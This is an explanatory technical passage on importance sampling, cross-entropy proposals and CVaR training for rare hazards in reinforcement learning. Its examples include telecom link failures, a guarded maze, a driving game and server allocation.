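Failure states and normal states do not overlap, so s′ alone shows which of the two produced it. The proposal q leaves f and g as they are and replaces ε with a higher rate, ε̂. In the ratio p/q, f and g cancel, which leaves only two possible weights:

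- ε/ε̂ after a failure
- (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) after a normal step

The trainer therefore needs no formula for f or g. Frank and colleagues compare against an older algorithm called ASA, which can adjust every transition probability separately but requires the trainer to know all of them first.

### Temporal-difference learning

The task is to find the value V(s) of each state s under a fixed policy. This is the average total reward from s onward, where a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k and γ is a discount factor below 1. The direct method, called Monte Carlo, runs the policy from s many times and averages the totals. Each run gives one noisy estimate, which is available only when the run ends.

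Temporal-difference learning uses a shortcut. On average, the value of a state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The algorithm keeps a guess for every state, and after each step it moves the guess for the state it just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward and α is a small learning rate, and r + γV(s′) is called the target. Suppose the guess for s is 50, the step gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state with a guess of 60, and γ is 0.9. The target is 56, and with α = 0.1 the guess rises to 50.6. The first guesses are arbitrary, but the real rewards at every step gradually correct them.

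When the steps come from the proposal, the importance weight w multiplies the target:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [w · (r + γV(s′)) − V(s)]

The target needs the correction because it is a sample from q, but V(s) does not, because it is the running average that the samples update.

### How the algorithm sets its own failure rate

The first experiment uses small random decision processes with ten normal states and one failure state. The failure probability ε is 0.001, γ is 0.7, a normal step earns about 1 on average, and a step into the failure state earns about 10,000. (The rewards are positive because ASA can't handle negative ones, but a large gain is as hard to average as a large loss.)

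If every normal step earned 1 and every failure 10,000, each normal state would be worth 36.6. Under the nominal distribution, 999 steps in 1,000 would give a target of 26.6, and the other would give about 10,019. The targets would average 36.6, but their standard deviation would be 316.

Raising the failure rate to 27.3% makes the weight of a normal step 1.37 and the weight of a failure 0.0037. Both weighted targets then equal 36.6, so every step gives the exact answer.

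That rate comes from a simple rule. Let T(s) be ε times the average target after a failure, here 10.0, and let U(s) be 1 − ε times the average target after a normal step, here 26.6. They add up to the value of the state, and the best failure rate is the failures' share of it:

ε̂(s) = T(s) / (T(s) + U(s))

Failures account for 91% of the reward in this example but only 27% of the samples, because a normal step leads to a state where failures can still occur, and the reward from those failures counts toward U.

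T and U are unknown at first, so the algorithm starts with ε̂ = 1/2 and keeps a running average of each. It updates T after every failure and U after every normal step, then recomputes ε̂. It uses the absolute values of T and U because rewards can be positive or negative, and it keeps ε̂ between a small number δ and 1 − δ so that the weights stay bounded.

The rule uses average costs, so it can undersample failures whose costs vary widely. If 99 cuts in 100 have no cost and the last has a cost of 100,000, the average is 1,000. The sampling rate that minimises the noise of a single update depends instead on the root-mean-square cost, which is 10,000, so it would produce up to ten times as many samples of these failures.

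### Results on random processes and on the network

On the random processes, the baseline was ordinary temporal-difference learning with eligibility traces, or TD(λ). It passes each correction back to states visited earlier, shrinking it by a factor of γλ per step. Frank and colleagues gave this baseline 2,300 real steps for every counted step, enough for a 90% chance of at least one failure. Over 5,000 counted steps, the baseline used 11.5 million real steps and the new algorithm used 5,000. The new algorithm still had the smaller error, averaged over 70 runs. It performed almost identically to ASA, even though ASA had complete knowledge of the process and could change every probability in it.

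The telecom network links ten North American cities. Building a link costs $500,000 a mile. Traffic earns income once a day when it is delivered, and each hour it goes undelivered costs 200 days of that income. Each link fails with probability 1/1,460 per day, about once in four years, and stays down for about 12 hours.

The policy was a fixed rule that started from a tree of nine links and added capacity to any link that reached 90% utilisation. A tree has only one route between any two cities, so cutting any link split the network in two.

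This network has far too many states for a table, so the value estimate was a weighted sum of 270 yes-or-no features, such as whether a particular link exists, is down or is nearly full, plus a constant. This version of the algorithm uses one failure rate for all states. Each episode covered ten simulated years, and a routing program had to run for every simulated day, so slow learning required a lot of computation.

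The new algorithm's estimate settled quickly, while the TD(λ) estimate fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same value. The learned failure rate was 0.155 per day. With nine links, this means each link fails about once in 54 days instead of once in 1,460.

Frank and colleagues give the natural chance of at least one failure per day as 0.00896, but nine links that each fail with probability 1/1,460 give 0.0061. Weights based on the larger number would overweight failures by a factor of about 1.5. Since both methods eventually reached the same value, the mistake is probably only in the printed figure.

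At the natural rate, a ten-year episode contains about 22 failures, so the baseline's problem was noise rather than a lack of examples. Rewards ranged from −10 million to 100,000. With a discount factor of 0.95 per day, the value of a state depends mostly on the next 20 days, and only about one 20-day period in nine contains a failure.

The weights can still multiply in this experiment because it used λ = 1. The algorithm applies each correction to all earlier days, multiplying it by 0.95 and the day's weight for each day it goes back. At the learned rate, the average squared weight is about 1.17, so the average square of the multiplier grows by about 5% per day (0.95² × 1.17 = 1.055). This is a mild form of the long-episode problem described earlier. A very small learning rate, starting at 1/32,768, limited the damage from any single large correction.

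### What the method assumes

The designers must know ε, because any error in it passes through the weights into the estimate. Frank and colleagues suggest that ε could be learned from data, but expect this to be difficult in practice.

Failures must also be independent of the agent's current action. A digger cutting a cable meets this condition, but a link failing because the agent overloaded it does not, and neither do most car crashes. The agent's earlier decisions can still change how much damage a failure does, since a network with spare routes loses no traffic when one link goes down.

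The most restrictive assumption is that the trainer can adjust only one number. Raising ε̂ produces more failures but doesn't change which failures occur. For example, a storm might cut two links at once, whereas independent failures at the natural rate would take down exactly two of the nine links on the same day only about once in 160 years. If g contains no storms, no value of ε̂ will produce one. If one failure in 100 is a storm, the learned rate of 0.155 produces a storm on about one day in 650, along with a hundred times as many single cuts, which the trainer may already understand well.

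Raising the rate link by link changes the mix of failures, g, but the failure weight ε/ε̂ is correct only if g stays the same. If the simulator cuts each link independently once every 54 days, double cuts rise from 0.27% of failure days to 7%. A double cut then needs a much smaller weight than a single one, and an algorithm that gives both the same weight counts double cuts about 26 times too often.

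A designer who has thought of storms can give them their own probability and weight. The method of Xu and colleagues, which also evaluates a fixed policy, is more flexible because it treats the environment as an opponent and learns a separate probability for each response the environment can make. The cross-entropy method also fits proposals with many parameters, as the next section describes.

### Improving the policy as well as measuring it

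Frank's 2009 master's thesis extended the work of Frank and colleagues to agents that learn their own policy. It combined the weighted update with SARSA, which learns a value for every action in every state and usually picks the action with the highest value. The agent now built the ten-city network itself, one link at a time.

The adjusted failure rate made almost no difference. Agents first built far too many links and then learned to remove the unnecessary ones, so their networks had spare routes for most of training. Cuts did no harm while there were spare routes, so the agents learned nothing from extra cuts. Link failures were a serious hazard only for the tree network, which the learning agents seldom used. The right failure rate therefore depends on the policy, and a designer can't always tell in advance which hazards will matter during training.

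Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, adjust the policy and the proposal in turn. Their method doesn't require anyone to say which events are important, though the trainer still needs a simulator with adjustable settings and known nominal probabilities. After each episode it makes two updates. The first changes the policy, using the gradient multiplied by the episode's importance weight. The second changes the proposal's settings, ψ, to reduce the variance of that weighted gradient:

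minimise over ψ: Σᵢ Var[ (p(τ)/q_ψ(τ)) · Gᵢ(τ) ]

where τ is an episode and Gᵢ(τ) is the change it suggests to the policy's i-th parameter. The average of the weighted gradient is the same for every ψ, so it is enough to reduce its average square, and each sampled episode gives an estimate of the direction in which to move ψ. Frank and colleagues choose the failure rate to reduce noise in the value estimate, whereas OFFER reduces noise in the gradient, which is what the learner actually uses.

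OFFER was tested on a modified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted to the right and all penalties were 1,000 times larger. An ordinary policy-gradient learner improved only on the normal landscape, which contributes little to the average penalty.

When the agent could tell which landscape it was in, OFFER learned to use the rare one in about 80% of episodes, which gives a rare episode a weight of 0.0125 and a normal one a weight of 4.95. This agent learned the normal landscape more slowly than the baseline, but its average penalty over both was far lower. When the agent couldn't tell the landscapes apart, OFFER used the rare one in about 90% of episodes, and the agent caught up with the baseline even on the normal landscape because the skills carried over between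 landscapes. If both landscapes took equally long to escape, the rare one would account for 91% of the expected penalty, so the share rule would give a similar rate.

A harder version had four adjustable settings. Two were triggers that both had to be on for the rare landscape to appear, and the other two made the car's conditions slippery or jittery. OFFER raised both triggers, while the other two settings ended at different levels from run to run. Nobody had to specify that the triggers mattered together, and a single failure rate could not represent that dependence.

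Ciosek and Whiteson prove that OFFER converges to a locally optimal policy if training stays in a well-behaved region around that policy. Their proof implies that a bad proposal can only slow learning, provided it gives every condition some probability. The robot that falls two ways is an example of how slow learning can be. OFFER also adjusts its proposal using only the episodes it has sampled, so it can't move toward a hazard that has never turned up. This might be a problem for a one-in-a-million event, though a 1% event turns up soon enough.

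*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses the same two weights and share rule to learn a policy for edge computing, in which phones and cars send computing jobs to a server at a nearby base station. As the user moves, the operator decides where to host the user's service next and whether to keep a backup copy on another server. A server failure occurs in 1% of time slots. The penalty for a failure without a usable backup is 4,000 or 15,000, depending on the experiment, compared with 2 to 10 for ordinary delays.

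Their algorithm is a version of Q-learning, which stores a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state and assumes that the agent will take the best available action afterwards:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [w · (r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b)) − Q(s, a)]

Siew and colleagues prove that the table version converges to the optimal policy for the true failure rate. With nine base stations there are 360 states and 90 actions, or 32,400 state-action pairs. Because failures don't depend on the action, the algorithm needs only one failure rate per state, which makes the rates quicker to learn.

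The agent learned sensible values. In one state, hosting the service on the ninth server had a value of −15 with a backup on the fourth server, −75 with no backup, and −81 with a useless backup on the same server. In tests at the true failure rate, the new agent had a lower average cost than all three baselines, and a much lower cost when a server failed. With nine base stations, its cost in normal operation was higher because it stored and moved backups.

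Two of the three baselines could not keep backups, so only the comparison with the third, ordinary Q-learning with backups, shows the effect of the sampling. Siew and colleagues say the baselines learned policies little better than random ones. At a failure rate of 1%, an agent sees about 100 failures in 10,000 time slots, so longer or better training might have closed part of the gap.

### Hazards that build up in ordinary steps

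All of these algorithms make failures more frequent, but temporal-difference learning can sometimes estimate the probability of a rare event accurately without making the event more frequent. Suppose a router's queue overflows if it climbs ten levels in a row, and at each level it climbs with probability 1/10 and otherwise empties. The probability of an overflow is one in ten billion, and estimating it to within 10% by direct averaging takes about a trillion attempts.

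A trainer who can start the simulator at any level needs far fewer runs. Starting it 9,000 times at each of the ten levels estimates each one-in-ten probability to within about 3%, and multiplying the ten estimates gives a result accurate to within about 10%. That takes 90,000 short runs, and hardly any of them need to come near an overflow. Temporal-difference learning does the same kind of calculation, working out the value of each level from the value of the next.

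In *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, Cheng and Weare (2024) prove a general version of this for least-squares temporal-difference learning, which counts the transitions between states and then solves for all the values at once. For a system with n states, the data needed for a given relative accuracy grows at most in proportion to n³, even when the data needed for direct averaging grows exponentially with n. In simulations with 20, 40 and 80 states, the error grew more slowly than their bound.

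The theorem requires the starting states to be spread over the whole system. When Cheng and Weare drew them in their natural proportions instead, the error grew exponentially, and with 80 states the equations usually had no solution. The trainer therefore still has to bias where episodes start. This bias needs no importance weights, because the method only estimates what happens after each state, regardless of how often the simulator starts there.

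The theorem also requires a path of reasonably likely steps from any state to any other, including the hazard. No such path leads to a link failure, because the network goes from normal operation to a cut cable in one jump with probability 1/1,460. Training must include enough of those jumps to estimate the losses they cause, so raising ε̂ is still useful.

The result also doesn't carry over to the step-by-step updates that Frank and colleagues use. Cheng and Weare point out that these updates converge very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur, even if the data contain enough information for an accurate answer.

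## A maze and a driving game where the cross-entropy method follows the agent's weaknesses

Frank's learning agents built networks with so many spare routes that the agents learned nothing from extra cable cuts. A useful proposal has to target whatever the current policy does badly, and that changes during training. Greenberg and colleagues designed CeSoR (cross-entropy soft risk), an algorithm that refits its proposal after every batch of episodes. It trains agents for CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes, and fixes a serious flaw in the method it builds on.

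### The CVaR policy gradient

An ordinary policy gradient makes the actions from good episodes more likely and those from bad episodes less likely. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a version for CVaR. It sorts a batch of N episodes by return, takes the return of the αN-th worst as a threshold q̂, and moves the policy's parameters in the direction

(1/(αN)) · Σ (Rᵢ − q̂) · gᵢ, summed over the episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q̂

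where Rᵢ is the return of episode i and gᵢ is the direction that makes that episode's actions more likely. With 400 episodes and α = 5%, only the worst 20 count. The factor Rᵢ − q̂ is never positive, so each of those 20 either has no effect or makes its own actions less likely. The agent learns directly what to avoid, but only indirectly what to do instead.

In an ordinary policy gradient, the trainer can subtract any constant from the returns without changing the average gradient. For CVaR, the gradient is correct on average only if that constant is the α-quantile, because a change in the policy also changes which episodes belong to the worst α. In an example from Tamar and colleagues, the return is Gaussian with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and α is 50%. Raising θ by 1 raises the CVaR by 1, so the true gradient is 1. Without the subtraction, the estimate averages 1 − 0.8θ. At θ = 2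 that is −0.6, so training would lower the returns.

In a test of the method on Tetris, clearing four lines at once scored 16 points and clearing a single line scored 1. Training for the 5% CVaR produced a lower average score but a higher CVaR than an ordinary policy gradient. The main difference was that the CVaR-trained agent avoided deep wells, narrow gaps that can score many points when a piece fills them but raise the stack in the meantime.

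At α = 1% and 200 episodes per batch, only two episodes in each batch count, so they also tried importance sampling. They changed the game's transition probabilities to favour next states s′ with a low estimated value V(s′), multiplying each probability by exp(−ω·V(s′)) and rescaling. This made training more than twice as fast. They chose the strength of the bias, ω, using episodes from the initial policy, whereas CeSoR refits its proposal throughout training.

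### A maze where the method gets stuck

In Greenberg and colleagues' guarded maze, the agent starts in the lower-left quarter and tries to reach a target worth 16 points. The agent loses one point per step, up to a total of 32. The shortest path crosses a guarded zone. In 20% of episodes a guard is there and deducts a random amount, exponentially distributed with mean 32. The agent can't tell beforehand whether it will lose points there.

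The average charge is 6.4 points and the long path takes about 8 extra steps, so the short path has the better average return. But the worst 5% of short-path episodes are the quarter with the largest charges among those with a guard. Charges in these episodes average 76 points, so the long path has a much better CVaR.

| Training method | Average return | CVaR at 5% | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
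| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 | Takes the short path |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 | Never reaches the target |
| Distributional learning for CVaR | −32 | −32 | Never reaches the target |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 | Takes the long path |

The third method learns the whole distribution of returns for each action instead of using a policy gradient, and it reaches the same result.

At the start of training, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short path and 10% by the long one. The CVaR policy gradient correctly taught the agent to avoid the short path, and by about the 15th batch up to half of the episodes took the long path. But none of these episodes was among the worst 20, so no update reinforced the long path.

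After about ten batches, the worst 20 episodes in most batches all scored exactly −32 because the agent reached neither the guard nor the target. The threshold q̂ was then also −32, so every factor Rᵢ − q̂ was zero and the gradient vanished. By the 30th batch, 90% of episodes scored −32. Greenberg and colleagues call this problem blindness to success.

They prove that an agent on such a plateau is very unlikely to leave it. Suppose 25% of episodes share the same lowest return. For the gradient to be non-zero, a batch of 400 must contain fewer than 20 of them, when the expected number is 100. If β is the share of episodes on the plateau, the probability of this happening at least once in n updates is at most

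n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With a million updates, this is less than one in ten million. Larger batches reduce it further, because they make a large deviation from the expected share less likely.

Starting from a policy trained in the ordinary way doesn't help either, since it already prefers the short path. Tamar and colleagues suggest adding tiny noise to discrete returns so that their theory applies. In the maze, this would make the gradient non-zero but uninformative, because the noise would determine which of the roughly 360 equally bad episodes counted as the worst 20.

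### One round of CeSoR

CeSoR needs a context that the trainer can control, which in the maze is whether a guard is present and how much the guard charges. The proposal has two parameters, the probability of a guard and the average charge, which start at their nominal values of 20% and 32. Round m of M goes as follows:

1. Draw 400 contexts, 80 of them from the nominal distribution p (the reference episodes) and 320 from the current proposal q.
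2. Give each reference episode a weight of 1 and each of the others p/q, clipped to between 1/5 and 5.
3. Run all 400 episodes with the current policy and record the returns.
4. Find the 5% quantile of the reference returns and the 20% quantile of the returns under q. The higher of the two is the threshold for the proposal.
5. Refit q by weighted maximum likelihood to the contexts of all episodes at or below that threshold. In the maze, this means taking a weighted average of how often the guard was present and another of the charge.
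6. Set the policy's risk level to α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α)·m/(0.8M)).
7. Update the policy with the weighted CVaR gradient, using the α′-quantile of the reference returns as its threshold.

Steps 4 and 5 apply the cross-entropy method. The standard version works toward a fixed level of failure, but CeSoR targets the worst 5% of returns, which depends on the policy, so it estimates that target again in every round. At first the threshold is the 20% quantile of returns under q, which is higher than the reference quantile, and the refit uses at least 64 episodes from q. Once more than 20% of the episodes under q fall below the reference quantile, that quantile becomes the threshold, which stops the proposal from moving on to ever more extreme charges.

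The reference quantile is a noisy estimate. With 80 episodes, the 5% quantile is the fourth-worst return, and the 1% quantile, which the driving game uses, is the worst.

Step 6 is the soft-risk schedule. Over the 250 rounds of maze training, α′ starts near 100%, falls to 52.5% at round 100, reaches 5% at round 200 and stays there. Early in training, nearly every episode contributes to the gradient, including those that take the long path. Even if most episodes scored −32, the threshold would be higher, so the gradient would not vanish.

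### Why the maze needs both parts

Greenberg and colleagues also trained agents with only half of the algorithm. With the proposal alone, the agent got stuck on the same plateau, because the policy update still used only the worst episodes. With the schedule alone, the agent learned the short path, which has the better average. By the time α′ was low enough to make the short path unattractive, the agent no longer tried the long one.

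They explain that the schedule exposes the policy update to good strategies while the proposal maintains risk aversion, but exact importance weights would cancel the proposal's effect on risk aversion. At α′ = 100%, the weighted gradient is an unbiased estimate of the ordinary policy gradient for any valid proposal, so on average it favours the short path. For every later α′, the proposal likewise leaves the average gradient unchanged, so a correctly weighted proposal can only reduce the gradient's noise.

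The aversion to risk therefore probably comes largely from the clipping. Suppose q now produces a guard in 90% of episodes, with an average charge of 76, which is close to the worst 5% of short-path episodes. An episode with a guard who charges 150 has an exact weight of 0.035, which clipping raises to 0.2. Most episodes without a guard have an exact weight above 5, which clipping lowers to 5. Over a whole batch, including the reference episodes, the clipped weights raise the average charge for crossing from 6.4 points to about 18. The detour loses only 8 points, so even a risk-neutral update favours the long path.

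If this explanation is right, CeSoR relies partly on mild uncorrected oversampling, and its behaviour early in training depends on the clipping limits. Greenberg and colleagues introduce the limits only for numerical stability and don't report results without them.

### Following a failure region that moves

Early in training, the worst returns come from short-path episodes with a guard and a high charge, so the proposal shifts toward guards and high charges. Once the agent takes the long path, the guard no longer affects the return. The worst episodes are then those with an unlucky starting point or unlucky steps, and their contexts follow the same distribution as those of any other episode. Their weighted averages therefore estimate the nominal values, so each refit moves the proposal back toward p. In the example above, a single refit would lower the probability of a guard from 90% to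 about 34%. Without clipping, it would fall to 20%.

In the experiment the proposal did return to the nominal distribution, though more gradually. Greenberg and colleagues consider this harmless because the agent had already learned what it needed to. If the agent went back to the short path, episodes with expensive guards would reappear among the worst returns, and the proposal would shift toward such guards again.

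That recovery depends on the 80 nominal reference episodes in each batch. As the policy changes, it can become weak in conditions that the current proposal hardly ever produces, and the reference episodes would reveal this. They work well for a guard who is present 20% of the time, since about 16 of them contain one. They would help little with a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 episodes, because all 250 rounds contain only 20,000 reference episodes, and so about two examples. CeSoR can follow a failure region whose edges it already samples, but it can easily miss a rare one that appears elsewhere.

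### The driving game

In the driving game, the agent follows an erratic car for 30 seconds and tries to stay close without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car randomly chooses to drive straight (probability 0.35), accelerate (0.3), decelerate (0.248), change lane (0.1) or brake hard (0.002). The agent acts every half second and sees the lead car's position after a 0.7-second delay. The context is the lead car's sequence of 20 actions, and the proposal changes the five probabilities. The target is the worst 1% of episodes, and each batch again contains 400.

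Hard braking occurs in 3.9% of episodes, about 16 per batch, so it isn't very rare on its own. The difficult episodes combine events, such as several decelerations in a row. The cross-entropy method raised the probabilities of lane changes and hard braking. For most of training, the average return of the sampled episodes was close to the true 1% CVaR.

CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines. Its agent kept a safer distance, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare collisions that the ordinary policy gradient agent had in tests. The agent that used only the CVaR policy gradient stayed much too far behind, and its CVaR was worse than the ordinary agent's. In a second run of the experiment, each half of the algorithm alone had a worse CVaR and a worse average than the two together.

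The proposal draws the leader's 20 actions independently, so it can make hard braking more common but can't target particular sequences, such as two hard brakes in a row or one just after the leader has accelerated. If the proposal raises the probability of hard braking tenfold, to 2%, an episode with two hard brakes has an exact weight of about 0.014. Clipping raises this weight to 0.2, so the agent trains as if such episodes were 14 times as common as they are.

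### A badly chosen proposal family

Greenberg and colleagues' third task is to allocate servers to user requests. An episode lasts an hour, and the agent can add or remove one server each minute. A new server takes two minutes to start working. Both servers and user waiting time cost money. About once in 72 episodes, a sudden event doubles the rate of requests, which then slowly returns to normal. The target is again performance on the worst 1% of episodes.

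An ideal proposal would produce one such peak in nearly every episode. The only parameter here is the probability of a peak in each second, so the number of peaks per episode is binomial. If the average is one peak, 37% of episodes contain none and 26% contain two or more, a number that almost never occurs under p. CeSoR still reduced the CVaR cost by 17% compared with the CVaR policy gradient and by 44% compared with the ordinary policy gradient. Its average cost was 7% higher than the ordinary agent's and 33% lower than the CVaR policy gradient's. The CVaR policy gradient agent always ran eight servers, while the CeSoR agent normally ran five and added more during a peak.

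The choice of a 20% share in step 4 mattered more here than in the other tasks. Shares between 5% and 30% all worked in the maze and the driving game, but with servers the proposal failed to move toward peaks when the share was 30%. The reason can be seen in a simplified case where each episode has either one peak or none, and the peak episodes are always the worst. If the refit keeps the worst 30%, most of the kept episodes have no peak and carry nearly full weight, while the peak episodes carry less weight the more often q produces them. The proposal then stalls when about 5% of its episodes have a peak. With a 20% share, that proportion keeps rising until nearly every episode has a peak. Greenberg and colleagues point out that the failure at 30% is easy to notice, since the sampled episodes are no worse on average than the reference ones.

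### What CeSoR requires, and how strong the evidence is

The main limitation Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge is that the trainer must control at least some of the training conditions and choose a family of distributions for them. The algorithm also works only with policy-gradient methods, although other risk-averse methods have the same problems. They prove that CeSoR converges to a local optimum, but the proof assumes continuous returns, so it does not cover the plateau in the maze. They describe the schedule as a heuristic, and neither it nor the proposal is provably optimal.

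The experiments are small. The maze policy is a linear model, and the other two policies each have one hidden layer, with 32 and 16 neurons respectively. The confidence intervals come from resampling episodes, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

The maze agent also sees only its position, and a policy that observes only the current state can't maximise CVaR in general. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that the best policy usually depends on what has already happened in the episode. For example, an agent that has received a large penalty can no longer avoid a bad return and should limit further losses, while one that has done well so far can take some risk.

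### Families of tasks

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to agents that must adapt to many tasks, such as walking with different body weights. The agent isn't told which task it has and must work it out over several episodes. The objective is the average return over the worst fraction α of tasks, with each task scored by its average return.

The paper proves that, with this change, the trainer can subtract any constant from the returns without biasing the gradient. Ordinary CVaR restricts this choice because the policy affects how likely each bad episode is. Here the trainer draws the tasks, so their probabilities don't depend on the policy. The trainer can therefore use modern algorithms that subtract a learned estimate of each state's value.

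The new algorithm, RoML, fits its proposal over tasks in much the same way as CeSoR, but its policy update uses every sampled task and no importance weights. RoML uses weights only to estimate the quantile and refit the proposal. If the proposal matched the worst α of tasks exactly, every sampled task would have the same weight, so the policy update would not need weights. Otherwise the agent trains for average performance over the tasks the proposal produces, which only approximates CVaR.

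In simulated running and walking tasks with α = 5%, RoML had a better average CVaR than the algorithm it was built on in all 18 comparisons, with 30 training runs each. Some gains were clear, such as a rise from 1,072 to 1,259 for a cheetah with varying body mass. Others were smaller than the variation between runs, such as a rise from 1,140 to 1,141 in one task with ten varying properties. The average return over all tasks also improved in five of the 18 comparisons. Simply discarding all but the worst 5% of tasks failed, with a CVaR of 38 for the same cheetah.

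The paper also tests whether the proposal has to follow the agent. A simpler sampler drew 100 tasks at the start, then trained the agent only on the five with the lowest returns. In four environments, it did about as well as ordinary training or worse, and always worse than RoML. In one of them, the CVaR was 1,340, compared with 1,536 for ordinary training and 1,697 for RoML. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of following the agent, because training on only five tasks can by itself make an agent do badly on the rest.

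RoML needs to know the true distribution of tasks. As with the robot that falls two ways, a proposal family with a single peak can oversample only one cluster of difficult tasks. If the tasks have no natural order, as when each is a different set of objects to classify, a sample of difficult tasks gives little information about which others are difficult.

### Using every episode without oversampling

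*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) trains for CVaR using all the episodes and without controlling the simulator. It replaces each return R with min(R, C), where C is a cap, and maximises the ordinary average. The paper proves that if C equals the α-quantile of the returns of the CVaR-optimal policy, any policy that maximises the capped average also maximises CVaR.

Of the two driving policies described earlier, the fast one earns 10 in 95 episodes out of 100, 0 in four and −100 in one, and the slow one always earns 7. If these are the only choices, the slow policy has the better CVaR at 5%, so the cap is its 5% quantile, 7. The fast policy's capped average is then (95 × 7 − 100)/100 = 5.65, below the slow policy's 7, because the cap removes the reward for doing better than the slow policy but keeps the full penalty for the crash.

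In practice nobody knows the right cap beforehand, so Mead and colleagues start from a minimum value, such as one slightly above the return of an agent that does nothing, and gradually move the cap toward the quantile of the current policy's returns. They also change the reward at each step so that the rewards add up to the capped return.

The return-capping paper criticises the soft-risk schedule because it starts by training a risk-neutral policy, which can get stuck if the safe policy is very different. The paper's version of the guarded maze makes this more likely by removing the 32-point limit on step costs. An agent that never reaches the target then loses about 160 points, so even the short path has a better CVaR than never reaching the target. Return capping found the long path in all six training runs. The CVaR policy gradient never reached the target, and a version of it built on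 PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, found the long path in two of six runs.

The result depends heavily on the minimum cap. In the maze, the theoretically correct value led the agent to take the short path. A much lower value worked, probably because it let the agent try paths of any length at first. In a lunar landing task, the cap had to come from a risk-neutral policy, which took another 400,000 steps to train.

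Mead and colleagues did not compare return capping with CeSoR, so it is unclear which is better when the trainer can control the context. Return capping uses the information in the 95% of episodes that the CVaR policy gradient discards, but unlike CeSoR, it doesn't make hazards more frequent. This was enough in their maze, where the guard is present in one episode out of five. If a hazard occurs once in 10,000 episodes, most batches would still not contain it.

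## Road intersections: the same hazards with and without correction

CeSoR's clipped weights made the maze agent train as if expensive guards were more common than they are, which probably helped it. Clipping is only a partial correction. A simpler example shows what happens when a trainer applies the weights in full or leaves them out.

An agent can choose between two roads. The short road gives a reward of 10, but on 1% of trips a hidden hazard reduces the reward by 200. The long road always gives 6. The short road's true average reward is 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 8, so it is the better choice. If the trainer raises the hazard's frequency to 20% without using importance weights, the short road's average reward appears to be 10 − 0.2 × 200 = −30, and the agent learns to take the long road.

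The importance weights are 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 for trips with the hazard and 0.99/0.8 = 1.2375 for the others. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.05 × (−190) + 0.8 × 1.2375 × 10 = 8, so the agent correctly chooses the short road. The short road is better as long as the hazard strikes in fewer than 2% of trips, so an agent trained at any higher rate without the weights learns to take the wrong road.

### When the weights change the best policy

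Suppose the driver can see whether the hazard is present before choosing a road. When it is present, the short road gives a reward of −190 and the long road gives 6. When it is absent, the short road gives 10. The best policy is to take the long road when the hazard is present and the short road otherwise, whether the hazard occurs in 1% or 20% of trips. Training with and without correction therefore leads to the same policy.

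A warning that is only fairly reliable falls in between. Suppose a light flashes in 90% of trips with the hazard and in 10% of trips without it. When the light is off, the true chance of the hazard is 0.1%, so the short road is better. At the raised frequency the chance is 2.7%, just above the 2% threshold, so an uncorrected agent takes the long road even when the light is off. It earns 6 per trip, while a corrected agent earns about 9.4.

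Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, derive the general rule. Let τ be everything the agent has observed and done so far, and let θ be the conditions. The value of continuing with policy π is proportional to

Σ p(θ) · P(τ | θ) · V(π | τ, θ), summed over all θ

Replacing p with a proposal q changes how much each condition counts in this sum. But if τ rules out every condition except one, one term is left, and p(θ) only rescales it. Correction therefore changes the best policy only when the agent must choose a single action for both hazardous and ordinary conditions. This assumes that q gives some probability to every condition that can occur under p.

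The test used a racing game in which any stretch of track may have invisible black ice, where the car can neither brake nor accelerate. On average, about 6% of the track is icy. One agent trained on tracks drawn at the true rates. Another trained on an uncorrected curriculum, which favoured tracks where the agent seemed to have the most to learn. A third used the same kind of curriculum with a correction.

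The correction uses a second simulator instead of weights. At each step, this simulator copies the car's state and redraws the hidden ice from its true probabilities, given what the car has met so far. The agent learns from what happens in the second simulator, while the curriculum still decides which situations the car gets into. On new tracks at the true ice rate, the uncorrected curriculum scored 543, ordinary sampling 581 and the corrected curriculum 616. With ice on 40% of the track, the scores were 43, 95 and 195 respectively.

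The uncorrected agent was not overcautious, though. Its curriculum contained less ice than ordinary sampling would have produced, apparently because ice-free tracks allow higher scores and so leave more room for improvement. An uncorrected curriculum can make a hazard either too common or too rare.

In the two-road example, the agent chooses a road before it observes anything, so redrawing the hazard would return its probability to 1% and undo the oversampling. Redrawing helps when the hazard affects the situation well before the episode ends, for example when a car has already begun to slide. Importance weights keep the extra hazard episodes in both cases.

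### Reasons to leave the weights out

Importance weights make the hazard's contribution to training small again. If 20% of episodes contain the hazard and each has a weight of 0.05, the hazard accounts for 1% of the total weight, as it would under the original distribution p. The average update toward braking earlier on ice, for example, is then 20 times smaller than without weights. If the agent can see the ice, training without weights has the same best policy and should reach it sooner.

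*RedLight-VLA* (2026) describes a driving model that learns from recorded trips, most of which show steady motion. Rare manoeuvres such as hard braking add almost nothing to the average error that training reduces, so the paper gives rare examples larger weights. These weights are fixed in advance from how rare each manoeuvre is in the data, and none is below 1. According to the paper, multiplying errors by these weights without any other adjustment increases the total error, which acts like a higher learning rate.

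A trainer may also want the agent to be more cautious than the nominal average reward would make it. In the two-road example, raising the hazard to 20% without importance weights gives the agent the same objective as leaving it at 1% and raising its penalty from 200 to 4,000. This objective also matches CVaR at α = 5%, because the worst five short trips in a hundred are one with a reward of −190 and four with a reward of 10, which average −30. RoML relied on the same equivalence when it trained on the worst tasks without weighting the policy update.

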